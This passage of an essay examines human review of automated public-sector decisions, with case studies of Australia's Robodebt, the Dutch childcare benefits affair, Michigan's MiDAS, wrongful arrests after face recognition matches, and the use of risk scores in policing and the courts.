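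Reviewers in a benefits office rarely get such quick feedback. People wrongly refused benefits may never appeal, and those wrongly paid have no reason to complain. In another experiment, which the researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people also failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked.

Jones and colleagues also found that participants trusted language models more than human advisers (83% against 65%). The Dutch experiments found no such difference, perhaps because their participants saw only a prediction, while a language model can produce arguments for its answer. But Jones and colleagues deliberately picked hard questions. Students in a pretest got only 47% right, with two options to choose from. Participants therefore had little knowledge to check the advice against, and an experienced caseworker should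 be harder to mislead.

Trials with serving officials are rarer, and the best recent one did not include planted errors. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with eight adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. A language model suggested follow-up questions for the claimant or the employer, which the adjudicators could edit. Each adjudicator used the tool in alternate weeks. Their opinions of it did not match the measured results. All eight said it was useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and senior colleagues who compared the questionnaires blind saw no overall improvement.

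In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) found that generative AI improved answers on a document task at the Central Bank of Ireland by 17%, but did not help with everything.

### Why errors get through

Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on automation to how people allocate attention. After 200 correct files in a row, reading the next one closely feels like a waste of effort. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which 1.47% of clinical summaries written by language models contained something invented. At that rate, a doctor who checked 50 summaries a day would see less than one invention a day on average, but a health service that produced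 a million would have 14,700 summaries containing inventions. Doctors may catch an even smaller share of errors in ordinary work than they did in the study of doctors' messages, where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

Anchoring is a separate problem. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first tends to start from it and look for reasons it might be right. The evidence for this is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which people relied less on AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The remedy of having officials decide first makes them repeat the whole job, so the office loses most of the time it hoped to save.

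Reviewers under time pressure miss errors even when no machine is involved. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 requests a year from companies that want a judgment against a debtor who has not responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. A file has about 55 pages, and trained research assistants needed 14 minutes to review one. The court had granted all 92 requests that the researchers sampled, although six had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

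Checking is also hard because a reviewer often has to rebuild the reasoning. To verify that a claimant's income was below the limit, an official may have to find the same payslips, decide which ones count and redo the sum. Explanations can make checking harder by sounding convincing, but in the studies that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, they reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. Correcting a bad draft also takes effort, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) points out about doctors. In Colorado, adjudicators spent as much time editing drafts for complicated claims as they saved by not writing them.

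Finally, overruling the machine can be risky for the official. An official who rejects a correct recommendation has to explain why, whereas one who follows a wrong recommendation has done what many others would have done. There is less evidence for this mechanism, and it comes mainly from interviews. The 13 professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that relying on the system is rational for the individual where an office rewards speed and uniformity. Offices can change those rewards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

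### Ten thousand decisions

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the results worse, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. In an invented example, a machine makes 10,000 decisions about housing benefit and gets 3% of them wrong, so 300 are wrong and 9,700 are correct. Officials review them all and correct 40% of the errors, or 120. But they also overturn 2% of the correct decisions, which adds 194 new errors. With the 180 errors they missed, that makes 374 in total, compared with 300 without any review.

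Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × 300 > false-alarm rate × 9,700.

The catch rate therefore has to be more than about 32 times the false-alarm rate. Officials who catch 40% of errors can overturn at most 1.2% of the correct decisions without adding more errors than they remove. If they overturn 2%, they must catch at least 65% of the errors to avoid increasing the total. The table gives the number of wrong decisions left after review, starting from 300.

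| Share of errors caught | 1% of correct decisions overturned | 2% overturned | 3% overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 322 | 419 | 516 |
| 40% | 277 | 374 | 471 |
| 65% | 202 | 299 | 396 |
| 90% | 127 | 224 | 321 |

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in the 2025 study caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would be useful here only if they overturned fewer than 1 in 100 correct decisions.

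The required ratio depends on how accurate the machine is. If it got 20% of decisions wrong, the same officials would correct 800 errors and spoil only 160 correct decisions, so review would be worthwhile. If it got 1% wrong, the catch rate would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate for review to break even. An agency that upgrades its software and keeps the same reviewers could therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one without noticing.

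This suggests sending officials only the doubtful cases. Suppose the office can pick out 1,000 cases that contain 200 of the 300 errors. The same officials would correct 80 of them and change 16 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 236 errors in total. At four minutes a case, the review would take about 67 hours instead of 667. However, no official would see the other 9,000 cases, which contain the remaining 100 errors, and the office has to know where its machine is likely to be wrong.

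Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the machine's mistakes leave families without housing and the officials' mistakes pay a few people slightly too much, 374 errors may be better than 300. With the original rates, and leaving aside what the officials cost, review is worthwhile if a corrected error matters more than about 1.6 times as much as a new one. People can reasonably disagree about that ratio, but an agency has to measure both rates to know what ratio would justify review. Most laws on human oversight don't require agencies to measure either rate.

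### When reviewers do help

People are most useful when they know something that the machine doesn't. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either a manager or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. A manager may know things that are often missing from the data, such as that one analyst understands mining or that another is about to go on leave. The experiment did not test managers reviewing the algorithm's assignments, so it is stronger evidence for human judgement than for human review.

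The best recent result for review itself comes from the Los Angeles project. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students and gave each of them 12 of the debt cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Some students worked alone. The others had a language-model assistant that assessed whether each legal requirement was satisfied and linked its answer to highlighted passages in the file. Averaged across the legal requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and they were 26% faster. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

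This is the opposite of the average result in the earlier experiments, and the experiment's design probably explains much of the difference. A student could check the date of a last payment in seconds by clicking on a quotation, while finding the date might mean searching the whole file. It is less clear that a quotation would help someone judge whether a commuter's detour was "obviously" better. The students also had more than twice as long as the court's staff.

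Even in this experiment, false alarms outnumbered the defects caught. In 11 of the 204 reviews in each group, the case had a defect that should have ruled out a judgment altogether. The students without AI caught eight of these but wrongly rejected about 35 sound cases on the same grounds. They therefore made about 38 mistakes, while approving every case would have produced only 11. Students with the assistant caught nine and wrongly rejected about 17. Their reviews were still worthwhile if an unlawful judgment, which can lead to a debtor losing part of each wage, is at least twice as bad as making a debt collector file again. That seems right to most people outside the debt collection business, but it is a value judgment that can't be settled with accuracy figures.

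### Years of routine work

The Colorado trial gives some idea of how much a trial changes people's behaviour. Quality reviewers compared questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had actually sent in the same cases. They preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the historical ones 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the volunteers may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog, or they took more care because researchers were studying them. Reviewers in experiments may likewise be more careful than they would be in their normal work.

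Reliance may also grow with use. Spatola reports from his own research that after people got used to direct answers from an AI, they became worse at spotting even obvious errors. Staff turnover could make this worse, since officials who have only reviewed an AI's decisions may never learn to make one unaided. A trial that lasts an afternoon, or even the several weeks of the Colorado study, is too short to detect such a loss of skill.

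But long exposure does not always make people compliant. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health workers in New York whose computer system drafted replies to patients from October 2023 to August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts. Ignoring a draft was easy, and often correct, because the system drafted a reply to every message and 80% of the messages got no reply. A caseworker with a queue of recommended decisions and a daily target cannot ignore them as easily.

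Experienced staff may also learn which kinds of case the software gets wrong and warn each other, which strangers in an online experiment cannot do. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore want researchers to study the organisational problems of AI in government as well as the biases of individuals. Whether years of practice make reviewers better or worse probably depends on how often they find out they were wrong.

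## Automated tax collection and benefit recovery in practice

Inquiries, audits and court cases in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan show in fair detail what an agency does when the rule behind every file is wrong and the people who wrote the rule also handle the complaints. An experiment can show whether a reviewer notices a bad file, but it can't show this. In all three places, an agency demanded money from large numbers of benefit recipients, many of whom owed little or nothing.

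### Australia: a year's pay divided by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It relied on simple arithmetic. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's report.

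Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. But the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid someone over a whole year. The department compared this figure with the income the person had declared and asked them to explain any difference. If the person did not explain it satisfactorily, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

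In a simplified example with invented amounts, a student works for the first half of the tax year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. She then goes back to university, earns nothing, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

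Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The department's 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,435.

She could get this bill by answering the first letter truthfully. It asked people to check the employer's name and the total, and many confirmed them because they were correct. Nobody warned them that the system would then average the total. As the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

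### The checks that Robodebt removed

The department had compared its records with other agencies' data for decades, but a mismatch used to be only a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to supply exact pay details. They sometimes averaged income when they could find no better evidence. The averaging seldom overstated anyone's income and drew few complaints, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its report on a later investigation into six people involved in Robodebt.

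Robodebt made recipients do work that officers had done. They had to account for wages from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

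Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that the system would average most people's income by default. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online programme, according to barnoldlaw's overview.

The department could not simply have put the officers back, because the expected savings depended on doing without them. It had found 866,857 mismatches for three tax years, far more than its staff could investigate. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. But the online system worked so badly that the department eventually had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries.

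### What ministers knew

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told two ministers in a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. One of the two, Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. But by early March the cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

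The Royal Commission concluded that the proposal was likely to mislead cabinet, and that Morrison had failed to make sure officials followed up the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission took a milder view of Morrison. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them that the revised scheme would not use averaging. By the time cabinet approved the scheme, two of those colleagues had realised that it would use averaging, but had come to believe that this was legal.

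In the Anti-Corruption Commission's view, Morrison had no reason to suspect any of this. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members worked mainly from finance department summaries. If Morrison had asked why the legal problem had disappeared, his officials would probably have told him they had resolved it.

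This is a convincing defence against a charge of corruption, but a rather alarming description of ministerial control. Cabinet had its own verification gap, because ministers were approving more proposals than they could examine and had to trust their departments' signatures. A minister who had recently signed a paper saying that the law must change might still have asked about it, but the question would have helped only if someone below him had been willing and able to answer correctly.

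### Nearly three years of complaints

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and welfare organisations had explained the averaging error to the government, but ministers defended the scheme. The Royal Commission accused the human services minister, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism. It also found that Christian Porter, then the social services minister, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had, as the Goulburn Post reported.

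The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked about the law. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the investigation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Ombudsman then reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used this report to answer critics for the next two years.

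Appeals did little to change the rule. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging alone couldn't prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

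When a recipient took the department to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice, and the Solicitor-General confirmed in September that averaged data couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. In November, the minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion, according to barnoldlaw's overview.

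The findings against Withnell and Wilson came 11 years after cabinet approved the scheme. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison.

### The Netherlands: who was chosen and what they had to repay

The Dutch tax office, which paid childcare benefits, used software to score applications for risk and treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). People often blame the childcare benefits affair on a discriminatory algorithm, but a risk score only determines whose file an official opens, not how much the family must repay.

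Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. The tax office interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't show they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. Suppose a family received €10,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove only €800. The office would demand all €10,000 back over the missing €200. Choosing files by lottery would have avoided discrimination in the selection, but the selected families would have faced the same ruinous demands.

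For years, the country's highest administrative court held that the law required this. In October 2019, it adopted a more proportionate interpretation of the same statute. Parliament had written a harsh law, but the tax office and the courts had applied it more harshly than it required.

Officials also made choices of their own. NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports that from 2012 they treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a document incorrectly or paying too little of their own share, and stopped benefits without giving reasons. Parents with missing paperwork therefore couldn't know what to send. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud.

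A Dutch parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). It also blamed members of parliament and the press for creating hype about fraud. Dutch politicians got the tough campaign against fraud they had asked for, whereas the Australian cabinet approved a scheme whose central feature was missing from the proposal. Those at the top of the Dutch government may have had fairly good control of it, but for years parents could not get parliament or the courts to protect them.

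### Michigan: how much difference did staff make?

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system decided many cases and imposed penalties on its own, while staff had some part in the others. The agency later reviewed both groups, so Michigan is a rare source of figures on real decisions made with and without human involvement.

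| Group of fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, interim figures from May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final figures from August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M* (2017). MIRS reports that the agency reversed nearly 70% of all 62,784 cases in the final review, which implies that it reversed a little over 40% of those with staff involvement.

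Human involvement may not explain why the error rate was half as high in the cases staff handled, because the agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random. If the cases that reached staff contained more real fraud, perhaps because the claimant had replied and the reply looked suspicious, that group would have had a lower error rate even if staff had approved everything the computer proposed. The boundary between the groups also seems to have changed. Early in 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but the final figures allow for at most 22,589.

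The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than those who don't. The agency's final review, by contrast, covered only people who hadn't appealed, and some of them had never received proper notice of the accusation.

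Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have committed fraud. In 72% of the reversals in the staff group, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and inferred that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

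About a third of the staff-involved cases reviewed by May 2017 were reversed because of averaging. Without those, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. Staff may have caught other kinds of mistake, but they let through many findings based on a bad rule, presumably because it was the agency's own. Cases that the computer decided alone had a further problem. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that faulty data imports often meant the system accused people without all the information it needed.

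Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and required trained staff to make them. Delay then became a problem, at least during the pandemic. By December 2022, the agency had not paid claims in nearly 80% of its roughly 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. A careful review that takes a year can harm someone waiting for benefits as much as a wrong decision.

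### Why pre-filled tax returns mostly work

Pre-filled tax returns are among the most successful forms of automation in government, though they share some features with Robodebt. They rely on figures from employers, and some countries treat a taxpayer's silence as agreement. Close to 40% of the tax administrations in the OECD's surveys can also pre-fill value added tax returns, according to a summary by RegFollower.

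The main difference is that income tax is usually charged on a year's income, so an employer's annual total is the figure the tax is based on. The Australian student's A$26,000 would have been correct on her tax return. Taxpayers also expect the form every year, can see the figures before they owe anything, and need only the previous year's records to correct them. They therefore have a good chance of finding an error while it's still easy to fix.

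Pre-filling tax returns doesn't work everywhere. Only about a quarter of the administrations pre-fill company returns, probably because a company's profit depends on judgements that no third party reports. The International Growth Centre's *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026) notes that tax authorities in developing countries face severe gaps in information. Pre-filling returns from poor data would quickly spread errors to many of them.

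Fraud detection, the main use of AI in tax offices, can also work well. Greece compares satellite images to find buildings and swimming pools that owners haven't declared, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025). An official can check a match flagged by the system by looking at the picture, so an owner whose blue tarpaulin was mistaken for a pool should be able to get the error corrected quickly.

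With the Greek checks, pre-filled returns and the old Australian reviews, someone can easily test the machine's output against a fact before it costs anyone money. Audit selection loses this advantage if officials treat being selected as evidence of guilt. Selection can also be unfair even when every audit reaches the right answer, because innocent people still have to go through an audit.

High adoption figures can overstate how much tax offices rely on AI, since an authority with one chatbot counts as a user. The OECD itself described adoption in tax administration as limited because of restrictions on using tax data, according to *OECD report finds limited AI use in tax administrations amid regulatory barriers* (Danes, 2025).

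### Fewer reviewers and cheaper inquiries

Some tax offices now have fewer people to check automated results. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. An office that loses a quarter of its reviewers has to select fewer cases, spend less time on each, or leave some unreviewed. By November 2025 the IRS was preparing to introduce AI agents in several offices, including the one that handles taxpayers' appeals. Britain, by contrast, announced plans in 2024 and 2025 to recruit about 5,500 more people for tax compliance work.

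AI agents could also restore some of the investigation that Robodebt removed. The department stopped contacting employers because officers' time was expensive. An agent could write to the student's employer, read the payslips and work out her income for each fortnight at very little cost, so an agency could afford to investigate all 866,857 mismatches properly. The agency would still have to choose to do this. If it told the agent to average her income instead, the agent would presumably do so, and with fewer staff there would be fewer people to object.

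### Where control failed

In Australia, the trouble began when the government committed itself to savings that the department could reach only by averaging people's incomes and doing without its own officers. The averaging rule was unlawful, and no officer examined each case before the system raised a debt. But the worst failure was in reporting errors to ministers. Many public schemes start with a serious mistake, and the government could have ended this one in early 2017, when newspapers were widely reporting the evidence. The scheme continued until late 2019 because officials withheld or explained away what they knew, and ministers preferred their reassurances to the evidence.

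In the Netherlands, human control failed mainly in setting goals and writing rules. More reviewers would have helped little if they had applied the same all-or-nothing rule, but officials who gave reasons and accepted late documents could have spared some families. Errors reached the courts, but for years the courts declined to treat them as such.

Michigan's main failures were in the averaging rule and in individual cases, where the computer imposed penalties from incomplete records. Poor notices made matters worse by keeping people from appealing in time, so the agency did not receive complaints that could have alerted it to the problems.

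A human in the loop would therefore have been most useful in Australia, where officers already knew how to find out what someone had earned. But they would also have needed permission to depart from the rule and a way to tell their superiors that it was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving front-line staff better channels for feedback, publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and including legal advice with proposals to cabinet. The government has since adopted the legal advice requirement, so a minister in Morrison's position should now receive the lawyers' warning with the proposal.

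## Automation in policing and the courts

Unlike front-line staff in Australia, police officers and judges can disregard a system's output without asking a superior. A detective can drop a lead, for example, and a bail judge can ignore a risk score. How much this freedom matters depends on how much of the decision the system leaves to a person, which ranges from almost nothing to all of it.

### Fines from a camera

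Camera fines leave the least room for discretion. Speeding fines, as in the automated Dutch system, are bound decisions that a computer can make alone. Newer cameras also detect behaviour, which is harder. Dutch police use one to detect drivers holding a phone, and an officer examines each picture before a fine is issued. In 2023 Tim Hansen was fined €380 for using his phone while driving, though he said he was scratching his head. The officer had only one photograph to check, which is about as easy as human review gets, and still approved the fine.

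### A match that should only be a lead

Face recognition leaves more of the decision to the officer, at least under written policy. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database, often of mugshots, and lists the people who look most similar, whether or not the culprit is among them. Police policies therefore often treat a match as a lead. For example, a policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a match does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest.

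Many departments ignore such rules. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) covers 23 departments whose records were detailed enough. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, mostly against their own policies. These departments kept and shared good records, so the proportion elsewhere could be higher or lower.

In St Louis, a detective investigating an assault uploaded a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask to a facial recognition program. It returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. The city's policy called such results "nonscientific" and barred officers from relying on them alone, so the police showed photographs to the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered very little. He first pointed to another man. After an officer encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, he picked Gatlin,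 who spent 16 months in jail. The lead detective later agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify anyone.

The line-up was not independent of the software's match, although it looked like the corroboration that the policy required. The software had chosen Gatlin because he resembled the man in the picture, and a witness comparing faces might well pick him for the same reason. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States and counts at least seven that followed line-ups of this kind. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology.

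The table shows what police failed to check in four cases. The details come from The Washington Post, from Yu and Wessler, and, for Angela Lipps, from MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

| Person arrested | Police investigating | What they failed to check | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Vernau | Miami | When he had used the bank, and what he had cashed | 3 days |
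| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | Whether the picture that produced the match showed the culprit | More than 5 months |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | Whether she had left Oklahoma | 6 months |
| Christopher Gatlin | St Louis | Whether anything else linked him to the crime | 16 months |

In Vernau's case, the software correctly identified him as the man in the picture, but the bank had sent police a picture of the wrong customer. Lipps's case began in the neighbouring city of West Fargo, where police ran a facial recognition search on the photograph from a suspect's fake identity card. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also searched the surveillance pictures. West Fargo police had the same match but charged nobody because they did not think they had enough evidence. Fargo has since restricted who may run searches and on which systems, according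 to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). None of its five new requirements concerns the evidence needed for an arrest.

Officers sometimes trusted a facial recognition match despite having evidence against it. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how a casino's software mistook Jason Killinger for a man it had banned. Killinger was carrying a valid driving licence with his photograph and a different name. The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest and use fingerprints to establish Killinger's identity. The officer said he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's licensing department. Killinger spent hours in handcuffs. This is the kind of automation bias that laboratory experiments look for.

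In several cases police also needed a warrant, so a second person had to approve the decision, but a judge knows only what the officer puts in the application. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) concerns Robert Dillon, whom police accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that he told police he had been more than 300 miles away. The complaint alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the image and a search of number-plate records that had not placed his vehicles in the county.

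A federal judge in Kentucky has given officers a stronger reason to check face recognition matches before making an arrest. In November 2026, in a lawsuit against a detective in the city of Florence, he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective immunity. The Washington Post had earlier found four arrests in Florence based on uncorroborated matches, and the local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use their judgement. Detroit, which paid Robert Williams $300,000 over a wrongful arrest, no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up.

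Nobody knows how often these mistakes happen. The fourteen known cases are few compared with the 3,100 departments that one supplier, Clearview AI, says use its software. But only seven states have laws that explicitly require police to disclose that they used face recognition, so an innocent person elsewhere may never learn that it led police to them.

### Immigration checks and police reports

American immigration agents appear to have reversed the rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its agents Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the news site 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. According to Thompson, they also said an agent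 could ignore a birth certificate that showed American citizenship. If agents follow this guidance, they add very little to the decision.

Software also writes some of the records that prosecutors and judges rely on. Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, drafts a police report from the audio of an encounter for the officer to correct. When police in Heber City, Utah, were testing such software, it produced a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background. Subtler errors, such as a wrong word about who reached for a bag first, are much easier to miss.

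The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that the AI report-writing tool Draft One did not keep its original drafts, which made it impossible to tell what the officer had written from what the AI had. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to keep the first draft and disclose that they used AI. Immigration agents have also used general chatbots. In November 2025 the federal judge Sara Ellis noted that an agent in Chicago had given ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to write the narrative for his report, which was supposed to be his own account as a witness.

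### Forecasting where crime will happen

A crime forecasting program divides a city into small squares, uses past records to predict which will have crime on the next shift, and suggests where to patrol. It does not identify suspects. Commanders and officers can ignore its suggestions, and some do.

Patrols produce the police records that the program uses to forecast crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but last year police recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. The program sends 60 of its 100 patrols to the first district and 40 to the second. If each patrol finds one offence, the new records again show 60 and 40, so the forecast seems correct and the data will never correct it. If the program instead sends all 100 patrols to the district with the higher forecast, the new records will show 100 offences there and none in the other.

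Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) that a program that learns only from what patrols discover can end up sending them to one place regardless of true crime rates. They proposed giving less weight to discoveries in places that police visit often. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a published forecasting algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This feedback loop should be much weaker for burglary, since victims report burglaries wherever the patrols are.

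The measured accuracy of crime-prediction software depends on the measure used. The Markup, a news organisation, compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with the crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched. Patrols can't have caused the mismatch by deterring crime, because the department said it hardly used the forecasts. By contrast, Mohler and colleagues (2015) found in two field trials, in Los Angeles and Kent, England, that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols following the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Some of the researchers had founded the company that sold the software and later supplied Plainfield.

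Both findings can be true. Crime in any one small square on any one shift is rare, so even the best forecast will usually be wrong. Those errors are tolerable if police use the forecast only to decide where to send a patrol car, but it is a poor basis for suspecting the people who live there.

### Judges and risk scores

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts now give the judge a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but the judge still makes the whole decision.

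*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) makes the optimistic case for risk scores, using records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City. In its simulation, releasing people in order of predicted risk could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime. But the New York judges never saw these predictions, so the simulation could not show what happens when judges can override them.

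Kentucky made a risk assessment mandatory in 2011 to reduce its jail population. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson compared more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their old habits, The Intercept (2020) reported. Total releases rose only slightly, because some defendants had previously paid their bail and gone home anyway.

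In Virginia, judges sentencing people for felonies received scores predicting each defendant's risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones. They found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because young people reoffend more often.

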